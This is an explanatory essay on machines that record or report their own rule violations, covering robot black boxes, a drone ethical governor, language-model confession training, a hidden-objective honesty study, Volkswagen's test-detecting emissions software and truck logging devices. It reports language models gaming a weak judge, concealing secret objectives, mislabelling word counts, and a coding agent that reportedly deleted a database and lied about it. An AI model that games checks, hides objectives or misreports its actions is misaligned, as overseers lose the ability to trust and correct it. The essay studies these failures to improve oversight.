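Even the zeros were ambiguous, because a broken recorder might also produce them. The investigators suggested a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was switched on and working. This would help if the zeros came from faulty sensors on a robot that still had power, but it would not distinguish a power cut from a lost Bluetooth connection, since either would stop the heartbeat from reaching the laptop. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons. They regretted interviewing the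 witnesses before reading the log, because reading it first would have helped them ask better questions.

These exercises show that a log can help settle a disagreement between witnesses, but they can't show how often it does. The published accounts mention no second team that investigated the same accident without the log, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The project team also wrote the scenarios and supplied the recorders, and none of the accounts describes an operator who hid or edited the data, as one facing a large claim might.

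### How far the aircraft comparison goes

In a 2022 World Economic Forum article, the project team compared the recorder to a "built-in witness" like the one on a commercial aeroplane. The technical comparison is reasonable because both devices store timed readings and overwrite old ones. Modern aircraft record more than 1,000 values. A flight recorder usually keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, according to the 2020 paper, while a crash recorder in a car may keep only 30 seconds. A short recording is enough for an aircraft because a crash stops the recorder and brings investigators to the scene. A robot that films someone in the bathroom may keep working and overwrite the images before anyone complains.

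Aviation also has investigators who read the recorder. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent for social robots and doubted that the English regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise to investigate robot accidents. Without one, a family in Rose's position would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

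The number of accidents is another difficulty. The same authors expect accidents to be more common with social robots than with factory robots, because social robots work close to untrained users in homes and streets that change constantly. They also count psychological harm and loss of privacy as accidents. If a million robots each had one reportable incident every ten years, there would be 100,000 incidents a year. They recommend an investigation team of at least five people, including a senior engineer from the manufacturer. If a five-person team spent a month on each incident, the work would occupy about 42,000 people full time.

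Airlines and hospitals handle large numbers of minor incidents by investigating most of them internally, and robot operators could do the same. But each operator would then be investigating itself, using records it controls. Aviation makes this work partly by separating safety investigations from blame. Investigators may not use the information they collect to punish individuals or support legal claims, so staff have less reason to hide mistakes. The black box's proponents also want its data to help establish accountability. Combining these aims will be hard, because liability gives operators a reason to keep poor records, while complete protection gives them less reason to follow the rules.

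Supporters of recorders have argued that they are worth the trouble even on cheap robots. In Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), the engineer Gregory Falco maintained that even robot lawnmowers can and should carry one. He and his co-authors, who included an executive of the insurer Swiss Re, expected pressure to come from insurers that want to price risk, courts that need evidence and customers who want to avoid danger. They did not ask for government mandates. They also wanted companies to publish their black-box data so that independent analysts could find faults and other manufacturers could learn from them.

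The reply on cost is persuasive for a simple recorder, since the 2022 draft allows a software-only version that adds little to the price of a robot. But that version gives up some of the protection that makes flight recorders useful, because software on the robot's own computer can fail with the robot, and whoever controls that computer can change the log. The 2020 paper described a rugged unit that would survive an accident. The argument about outside pressure is strongest for expensive machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars. The buyer of a lawnmower is unlikely to ask about its recorder, and an insurer may find it cheaper to pay a small claim than to read the data. For cheap robots, I think Winfield's legal requirement is more likely to work.

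### A draft without a successor

Winfield began writing the recorder's software in Python, as he described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), and planned to release it as open source after testing. He used a simulated robot because his real ones were locked in the laboratory during the pandemic, according to Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021). By May 2022 the project had tested recorders for several robots.

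The standard has advanced less. The Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* describes how the team presented it to robotics experts and policy makers at a British parliamentary roundtable. Winfield had promised further versions, but his *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025) reports only a presentation of the accident work. The project's March 2025 news mentions an award nomination but no new draft. Version 0.1, which leaves the checksum function undecided, still appears to be the only one published as of late 2026.

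There is also little sign of commercial adoption. The start-up Tribonix lent its exoskeleton for the 2024 exercise, but the researchers fitted the recorder specially for it. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Ethical Black Box in the Context of Human-Robot Dialogue* outlines a follow-on project, funded by a programme in Singapore, to log conversations between people and a support robot.

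## Robots and language models that report their own violations

The ethical black box leaves judgement to investigators. Other researchers have designed machines that check their own actions against a set of rules, either before or just after acting, and report any violations. If these reports were reliable, people could read only the violations instead of a fleet's full logs. But a machine that misjudges an action may repeat the mistake in its report.

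### A governor for armed drones

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an ethical governor for drones that select their own targets. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Its rules encode the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and the rules of engagement, which set out when and where troops on a particular mission may use force.

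Each rule is a logical condition. The ban on attacking cultural property, for instance, takes the form "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". When the drone's software proposes an attack, the governor converts sensor readings and map data into true-or-false statements and applies three tests:

1. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
2. If none applies, it checks whether the mission obliges the drone to attack this kind of target. If not, it blocks the attack.
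3. If there is an obligation, it searches for a weapon and release point that keep the expected damage to civilians and buildings within the limit for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Under the second test, the absence of a ban is not enough to permit an attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this makes responsibility easier to assign, because the operator has to acknowledge every obligation to use force before the mission.

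The team tested the governor in a simulation similar to a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters and proposed an attack. The fighters were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and notified the mission-planning software of the rule that applied.

That notice is a simple self-report about a violation that the drone proposed but did not commit. It is reliable only if the statement "target identified" is correct. The designers assumed that future drones could tell fighters from civilians. If the recognition software classifies a group of farmers as fighters, the governor may find no prohibition and allow the attack, and the drone will report no violation.

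### Reporting the people who overrule it

Arkin's group paired the governor with a responsibility advisor, a program that records who accepted responsibility for what. Before a mission, it checks whether the operator is authorised and when they last trained. It then displays each obligation to use force, followed by any prohibition that has changed since that training. The operator must accept them one by one and type their name before the mission can start.

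The advisor also handles overrides. In the design, one person can stop an attack, but a commander can overrule a refusal to fire only with coded approval from two people. The operator must also tick off every rule they are setting aside. The system then logs the override and notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the message to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the option to overrule a refusal.

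An override reverses the governor's decision, whether it was to approve or refuse an attack. A weapon can therefore be ready to fire because the governor approved the attack or because two people overruled its refusal. An investigator couldn't tell which happened from a log of only the weapon's final state, so the log needs separate entries for the governor's decision and the override.

By 2009 the group had built only part of the advisor. In a feasibility test, an experimenter posed as a novice user and worked through two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test did not measure whether the warnings change what operators do. Arkin told Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use the design.

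### A robot among the soldiers

Arkin also suggested, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, that a robot serving alongside soldiers could monitor the conduct of "all parties" and report infractions. He thought its presence alone might prevent some. He cites a 2006 Surgeon General's survey of US troops in Iraq, in which 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Only 43% of soldiers and 30% of marines agreed that they would report one for needlessly damaging private property.

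A robot with no comrades to protect might well report more violations than soldiers would. It would keep a separate record of the soldiers' conduct, outside their control. Its reports on its own conduct would offer less assurance, because the same recognition software would select the target and assess the result. If that software mistook a civilian for a fighter, the robot would miss the violation whether a soldier fired or the robot did. Arkin presented battlefield reporting as a potential capability and reported no test of it.

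### Certification that continues in use

A machine can also report that it is no longer fit to operate. Regulators certify a robot on assumptions about its parts and surroundings, which may stop being true once the robot is in use. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposed robots that keep checking whether they are still within the limits of their certification. The paper called this self-certification, although the robot can only detect that it has left those limits, or is about to, and respond. It can't renew its own certificate.

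A self-auditing robot stores a description of its parts and how each should behave, and another of the safety limits from its certification. Small programs called runtime monitors compare events with these descriptions as the robot works. If a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the robot can alert its operator or switch to another sensor. A monitor is simpler than the software it watches, so engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it meets a written requirement (formal verification). Such a proof shows that the monitor applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule captures what the regulator wanted or that the monitor's inputs are true.

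One example is a drone that must send its flight status to its user at least once a second. In temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, this becomes

□ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some point within the next second". Suppose the drone sends its status at 0, 0.9, 1.7 and 3.0 seconds. The first two gaps are under a second, so they comply. After the message at 1.7 seconds, the next is due by 2.7, so the monitor can report a violation then, without waiting for the message at 3.0.

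The monitor can also infer a violation from a broken part. The drone's description of itself includes this line:

working(antenna) ⇔ send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user)

The formula means that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send to the user and receive from the user. When a health check finds the antenna damaged, the monitor in the example infers that the drone cannot send its status and reports a critical failure. The formula doesn't support this inference, because a damaged antenna may have lost only reception. Fisher and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it to the drone's decision-making software to detect. If the drone can't send, the software may find another way to continue safely or make an emergency landing. Separate rules for sending and receiving would avoid the false report. A formally verified monitor would make the same mistake if the engineers had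 written it into the specification.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as sending. If the monitor counts the messages the software issues, the drone can pass every check even when a loose cable keeps those messages from reaching the ground. The ground station's record would reveal this at once. The rule also doesn't require the reported status to be true. Fisher and colleagues note that wrong data arriving on schedule are often harder to detect than missing data.

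Their paper describes a framework and does not test it on a working robot. They planned to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting rules automatically from long, informal safety documents would be extremely complex. They explain that the "self" in self-certification includes the manufacturer, on whose behalf the robot does the checking. A manufacturer with something to hide could therefore build a monitor that reports compliance even when the robot breaks the rules, as happened with the self-diagnosis of some diesel cars.

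### Which rules fit into a formula

A rule is easy to encode when each of its terms matches something the machine can measure. The further a rule is from measurement, the more its programmers have to decide on behalf of whoever wrote it:

| Rule | What the checker compares | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Send flight status every second | Times of messages | Whether sending or arrival counts |
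| Stay out of a mapped zone | Position and boundary | How much positioning error to allow |
| Do not attack cultural property | Target's position and a list of sites | Which sites count, and how close is too close |
| Cause no disproportionate harm | Expected damage and the target's importance | How much harm each target justifies |
| Treat people with dignity | No agreed measurement | What dignity requires in each situation |

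Arkin's prototype encoded proportionality as a grid, with five levels of military importance and four levels of damage. At the second level of importance, the grid permitted low damage but not medium damage. The programmers called these values purely hypothetical, but a real version would also need a cut-off. The governor would then report whether an attack satisfied the grid, and a court might not accept that the grid matches the meaning of the law.

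Charisi and colleagues explain why designers can't code "treat people with dignity" directly into a checker. The meaning of such a guideline depends on context, and designers can't anticipate every interpretation, so they can implement only a reduced version with one clear meaning. For example, they could forbid a care robot to enter the bathroom uninvited or to discuss a resident's health in front of visitors. The robot could obey both rules and still humiliate the resident by addressing every question to her daughter, and its self-report would list no violation.

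*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) describes verification at design time as "a partial solution" and recommends research on combining it with checks during use, especially for systems that keep learning.

### Confessions from a language model

Language models can apply instructions written in ordinary words, so they might be able to report on rules that don't fit into a formula. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train them to do so. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a "confession", a second output with three parts:

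- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether it satisfied each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, then one of its leading models, to write these reports. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards a model's better outputs. The model earned one reward for qualities of its answer such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scored the confession on whether it listed all the objectives, analysed compliance accurately and covered the uncertainties. The confession's score did not affect the reward for the answer.

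*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) compares confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can earn a reward for turning itself in and keep the reward for its bad behaviour. Aviation similarly separates safety investigations from blame. But rewarding confessions this way gives the model no reason to stop breaking instructions, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If an operator later used confessions to penalise answers in training, the model would again have a reason to conceal violations.

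OpenAI's example is a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", as if it had counted correctly. In the confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement and that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. The admission was useful, but a short program could have found the error by counting the words.

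OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke invented facts, scheming, broken instructions and hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring). Averaged across these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all runs. Because that total includes runs in which the model complied, the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half the runs, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The 4.4% is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tests were designed to provoke violations.

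In another experiment, OpenAI used a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell, which means the model had learned to exploit the weak judge. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed to comply. OpenAI explains this with what it calls a key assumption, that a true account with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false one that can pass the judge.

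That assumption is more plausible for invented stories than for omissions. A model could confess to a minor formatting error and leave out a fabricated source. To catch the omission, the judge would have to examine the answer about as carefully as if it were grading it. This may get harder as models take on work that few people can check, so the result with GPT-5 Thinking may not hold for stronger models.

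OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. There is little independent replication. In a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, Abhishu described trying to reproduce the main results on models of about 8 billion parameters and to test confessions under prompts that discouraged honesty. Moderators rejected the post, partly for insufficient quality, so it adds little support.

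### Asking a model about a secret instruction

A good test of honesty training starts with a model that gives false reports. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) set up such a test in *Spilling the Beans*, shortly before OpenAI published its method. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer from the model and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the 770 examples mentioned a secret instruction.

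The researchers then gave the model ordinary tasks with a hidden objective added. While planning a day trip, for example, it was also to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Its instructions told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective, and scored the replies with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

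Here P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The original model never admitted a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98 over four tasks, and falsely admitted a hidden objective in at most 1% of the control runs, where it had none. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The results for three of the tasks held up when the researchers also gave the model an innocent objective to use as a cover story.

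Starting with a multiple-choice question worked best, while more open questions led to more denials and refusals. Questions about harm also worked less well, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. An auditor who worded the questions differently might get a lower score.

An admission also shows only what the model was told to do. Models completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and the trained model admitted to having one whether or not it had succeeded. An investigator would still need a record of the model's emails to find out whether it shared the user's location. Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often the trained model completed its hidden objectives or evaded the automated monitor.

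### False confessions

False admissions cause the same problem at scale as the automatic checker's false alarms. If one agent in a thousand had a hidden objective and 1% of the others falsely admitted to one, only about one admission in eleven would be real.

Some models make false admissions far more often than others. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how three models answered questions about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to each of four traits in seven or eight of 40 questions (17.5% to 20%), while two Qwen models from Alibaba did so in at most one question per trait. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, because ordinary models occasionally invent citations. Forty questions are also too few to rule out a problem, since no false admissions in a random sample of that size is compatible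 with a true rate of up to about 7%.

None of the three models had gone through OpenAI's training, which may reduce false confessions or add to them. OpenAI says errors in its models' confessions are typically benign. A wrong confession can still take up a reviewer's time, and a busy operator may start ignoring confessions if most of them don't reveal a real violation.

### When the same fault affects the action and the report

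The main objection to self-reporting is that whatever caused the violation may also corrupt the report. Suppose a model misreads an instruction to use data from the last financial year and uses the calendar year instead. If it makes the same mistake while writing its confession, it will report that it followed the instruction.

Even a small overlap between a machine's faults and its checker's can greatly increase the number of unreported violations. Suppose a machine wrongly takes a forbidden action 1% of the time and a checker misses 1% of such actions. If they fail independently, one action in 10,000 is an unreported violation. If a tenth of the machine's errors have a cause that also disables the checker, such as a shared faulty camera, the rate rises to about one in 900. Reducing the checker's other errors would then barely lower the rate.

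How much the objection matters depends on why a violation goes unreported:

| Type of violation | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The machine misinterpreted the rule | A model uses the wrong financial year |
| Unnoticed violation | The machine had the right rule but no sign that it had broken it | A drone sends messages that never reach the ground |
| Concealed violation | The machine had the information and its report denied the breach | A model denies a hidden objective that is in its instructions |

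The best evidence concerns concealment. Li and colleagues tested it directly, and OpenAI found that its model would confess to behaviour it had concealed when answering. But Li and colleagues ordered their model to keep a secret, and a model under orders may not resemble one whose dishonesty arose naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt about models trained to lie or conceal information.

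A false report doesn't show which type of violation occurred. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that reportedly deleted a live database and then lied about it. Concealment would be the likelier explanation if the agent's records showed that it had received confirmation of the deletion, but the false report could be an error if the confirmation never reached it.

The evidence supports the objection for honest mistakes and unnoticed violations. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding the confession separately removes a reason to conceal violations, but the same model still writes both the answer and the confession.

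A separate component offers more protection if it doesn't depend on the same inputs. For the drone's one-second rule, that component can be a timer, which needs no other information about the flight. A rule against driving into obstacles is harder to check. A monitor that relies on the car's recognition software will repeat its errors, while a monitor with separate recognition software may become too complex to verify. *Certified Control* argues that conventional runtime monitors are insufficient for autonomous vehicles and reports tests of an alternative in simulation and on a physical racecar. A second language model could review the first one's confession, but models trained in similar ways risk making the same mistakes.

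The remaining reply is to check reports of what happened against evidence that the machine did not produce. A ground station can confirm that messages arrived, and a mail gateway can show what an agent sent. OpenAI's training works without definitive labels of whether the model complied, and OpenAI points out that anyone who had such labels could penalise the violation directly. Self-reports are therefore most useful for rules that are hard to check, but their errors are also hardest to find there.

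An operator can still check a random sample of the reports that claim full compliance. If all the reports in a sample of 3,000 are true, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such reports is false. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours. The result would hold only for the tasks and the model version in the sample.

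## Cars and trucks that keep the record of their own compliance

Cars and trucks reported on their own compliance long before language models did, and in far greater numbers. Their makers, owners and regulators have had years to get around the recording devices or find out what they miss. Volkswagen's diesel cars, American trucks with electronic driving logs, and cars that crashed while software was steering each went wrong in a different way.

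### How a car reports on its own exhaust

Since model year 1996, new passenger cars in the United States have had to carry on-board diagnostics. This software runs in the car's computer and checks the parts that affect emissions. When a check fails, it turns on a dashboard warning light and stores a fault code for the mechanic. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, requires the system to work for the actual life of the vehicle.

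Regulators worried mainly that clean cars would pollute more as their parts wore out. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet* cites estimates that malfunctions cause about half of all emissions from late-model vehicles. Self-diagnosis was also cheap, because most of it was extra software on a computer the car already had. The federal government estimated in 1996 that it added $61 to the price of a new car.

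California came to rely on these reports in its periodic inspection, the Smog Check. The technician confirms that the warning light works and connects equipment that reads any stored faults. For model years 2000 and later, the inspection no longer has to include a tailpipe measurement.

An owner might try to pass by wiping the computer's memory on the way to the inspection. Wiping it also resets the "readiness indicators", which show which self-checks the car has completed since the last wipe. If too many are incomplete, the car fails and the owner has to drive it for about a week before trying again. A car therefore can't pass Smog Check when its record is missing, whereas Zhao left open what should happen when an AI agent's record is missing. But this protects the record only from the car's owner, not from the manufacturer, which decides how the self-checks work.

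The manufacturer also does most of the official testing. It certifies that its vehicles meet the standards and later tests some of them in use. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, tests only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Software that recognised the test

The standard test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile, so anyone can work out how far the car should have travelled at any moment. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres.

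Volkswagen's engine software could recognise an emissions test. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the method from the software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The code sits in an engine computer made by Bosch, under the innocuous name "acoustic condition". When the engine starts, the software checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges are so wide that the car almost always starts in its low-emission mode.

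The software then measures the distance d that the car has covered by each moment u. For every official test i in its memory, it holds a lower limit L and an upper limit U on that distance. The car can stay in low-emission mode only while at least one test satisfies

Lᵢ(u) ≤ d(u) ≤ Uᵢ(u) at every moment u so far.

Once the car strays outside the limits for one test, the software permanently rules that test out. A car that covers 20 kilometres of motorway in ten minutes, for example, has already gone further than it would in the whole city test. When the software has ruled out every test, it switches to the mode for ordinary driving. Other conditions, such as the number of engine revolutions, can also trigger the switch.

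Early versions of Volkswagen's firmware had no distance profiles, and later ones had seven and then ten. The newer firmware also checked the steering for three of the ten. If the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second, the firmware ruled out those three tests, because a car on rollers doesn't need to turn corners.

If this detector mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car ran clean for a little longer and nobody complained. Missing a real test would have exposed the scheme, so the software treated every trip as a test until the evidence ruled that out. General Motors had done something similar in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the cars ran a dirtier fuel mixture whenever it was on. The company had to pay an $11 million fine and carry out a recall.

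Keeping emissions low all the time would have reduced the fuel economy of Volkswagen's cars and increased wear. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general, which alleged that the soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to meet a requirement of 120,000. They examined 926 versions of the engine software and, in 406 of them, found code that could make a car look compliant, a potential "defeat device" under US law. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, a supplier, wrote the code and Volkswagen enabled it.

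### Three cars on the open road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had heard of European diesels that passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It hired West Virginia University to take measurements in the United States. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three diesel cars with portable analysers and drove them on five California routes covering cities, highways and hills. Before the drives, they checked the cars' diagnostic memories and found no fault codes.

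Two of the cars also went through the official test at the state's laboratory. The limit for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant at issue, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | On the rollers | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | No result reported | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the hills |

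The report did not name the makes. The university later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The Congressional Research Service identifies the car that could meet the targets as a BMW, which suggests that compliance was technically feasible.

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as it had on the rollers. The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra pollution from cold engines can't explain the gap. The team also drove Car B for nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit over the trip but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a test of only those stretches would have missed the excess.

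Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general, but their results were enough to start an investigation. Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem was to blame and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, about sixteen months after the report. The first federal notice covered roughly 482,000 cars, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The U.S. total rose to about 590,000 when larger engines were included, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

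EPA could have put every Volkswagen in the country through the standard roller test and passed them all, because the cars broke the rule only when nobody was checking. The sampling formula given earlier assumes that an inspector who checks a violation will recognise it, which was not true here. A week after its first notice, EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices and told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to find them.

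The diagnostics had failed too. In January 2016 California accused Volkswagen of 13 violations, including failure to meet the diagnostic requirements, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The fault memory was clean, probably because no part had broken. The engine computer was underusing working parts, and the same computer reports its own status through the diagnostic port.

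So a self-report can be false by design. Sealing Volkswagen's fault records would only have preserved the false report. California has studied "OBD III", a system in which cars would transmit their fault codes wirelessly and owners could skip the inspection. Under that system, Volkswagen's diesels would still have reported no faults.

### Trucks that log their drivers' hours

The truck rules had a different weakness, because even an accurate log could fail to make the roads safer. American truck drivers may generally drive for no more than 11 hours between rest periods of at least 10 hours. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most interstate drivers have had to use an electronic logging device. It connects to the truck's engine and automatically records the time, place and distance whenever the truck moves. The driver still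 has to enter other work, such as loading. The trucking company keeps the records, and inspectors can ask to see them at the roadside.

The Department of Transportation predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by keeping tired drivers off the road, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether it did in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*. They combined millions of roadside inspections with all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. This let them compare carriers of different sizes across three periods: the months before the mandate, a first phase of light enforcement, and the strict enforcement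 that began in April 2018. Many large companies already used the devices, so the mandate changed less for them than for small firms and owner-operators, the independent drivers who own their trucks.

The most serious violations of the hours rule fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019).

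Crashes did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose by 11.6% for owner-operators and 9% for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. Unsafe driving infractions rose for carriers of every size, especially small and medium-sized firms that had not used electronic logging devices before.

Many drivers are paid by the mile, so an enforced limit on hours also limits their income unless they drive faster. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, at an average of 60 miles an hour, must average more than 65 to cover them in 11. Scott told FreightWaves that speeding tickets went up "for the smaller guys". Scott and colleagues draw on the criminological concept of offense displacement, in which people who are blocked from committing one offense turn to another that is easier to get away with.

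The national totals are harder to read. An earlier version of the study gave these weekly averages, which The Truckers Report's *Whoops! ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents, Unsafe Driving Behavior, Says Report* reproduces:

| Period | Truck crashes a week |
|---|---|
| Year before the mandate | 1,717 |
| Light enforcement | 1,912 |
| Strict enforcement | 1,703 |

The light enforcement phase fell in winter, when bad weather causes crashes anyway. The figure for strict enforcement is slightly lower than the one for the year before, which hardly fits the article's headline. The government's promised reduction comes to about 35 crashes a week, or 2% of the total, and seasonal changes over a few months could easily hide an effect that small.

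The comparison between carriers is better evidence, but it assumes that crashes at small and large firms would have followed the same trend without the mandate. It also covers only about the first nine months, and drivers and firms may have adjusted since, for example by moving to hourly pay. The study supports the conclusion that small carriers improved most in what the device monitored and that their crashes did not fall, but not the broader claim that the devices made roads more dangerous.

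The rise in speeding suggests that the limit on hours had begun to constrain drivers, because a driver who can fake the hours has no need to speed. Some drivers surely did learn to falsify electronic logs instead of paper ones.

Better compliance with a logged rule doesn't necessarily serve the rule's purpose. The device measures hours at the wheel because it can't measure tiredness, and the hours rule doesn't cover speed. Police and inspection records, which neither the drivers nor the device makers had written, revealed the problem. An operator that judged its trucks by the hours log alone would have seen a large improvement and no sign of the problem.

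### Device makers who certified themselves

The logs could also be wrong, because the companies that sold the devices were the ones vouching for them. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, publishes a list of registered devices, which it describes as a list of vendors who have certified their own products. A trucking company could pick a device from the government's list without knowing that nobody in government had tested it.

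By December 2025 FMCSA had removed hundreds of devices from the list, 62 of them that year, according to Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025). On 1 December it announced a stricter procedure for new applications. Staff now verify the maker's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures, and compare each application with those already approved, revoked or under review, according to CDLLife. The comparison should make it harder for a maker to bring back a banned device under another name.

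These steps cover the paperwork but omit the test that would matter most, in which an independent laboratory drives a truck with the device on board and compares the log with what the truck did. Canada requires third-party certification, but Wiseman (2025) notes in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process* that the American agency did not adopt that requirement.

FMCSA revoked nine more devices in February 2026, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes nine ELDs; carriers have 60 days to replace noncompliant devices* (2026), and a later FMCSA notice announced the removal of another 12. Carriers have up to 60 days after each decision to switch. In the February case, drivers who still used a revoked device after 14 April risked an order to stop driving. The grace period is fair to firms that bought the device in good faith, but it lets trucks keep producing official records for up to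 two months with equipment the regulator has rejected.

Compliance records can fail here without a conspiracy like Volkswagen's. A careless maker can sell a device that loses data, and its customers may not notice or mind. The devices record violations by the same firms that buy them, so a lenient device may sell better than a strict one.

### The crash data that Tesla could not find

An accurate record can also be inaccessible. In 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged hit a parked Chevrolet in Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, admitted he had been distracted. Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla, and the case depended partly on what the car had recorded.

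The car's Autopilot computer had assembled a "collision snapshot", a file with video, data from the car's internal network and readings from its crash recorder. It sent the file to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash and received an acknowledgement, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, misdirected police* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts. The computer then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice at the time, according to Washington Post reporting cited in PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Tesla had designed the snapshot and decided what went into it. After the upload, the only readily usable copy was on Tesla's servers.

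In the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker called greentheonly, who is known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. When they met, he plugged in a drive with a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to the Post's account, quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025).

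The recovery was possible because computers usually delete a file by marking its space as free, and the contents remain until new data overwrites them. Working from a copy was also prudent because, as PC Gamer points out, switching on the original unit near an internet connection could have been a bad idea, given how the system handled files it had uploaded.

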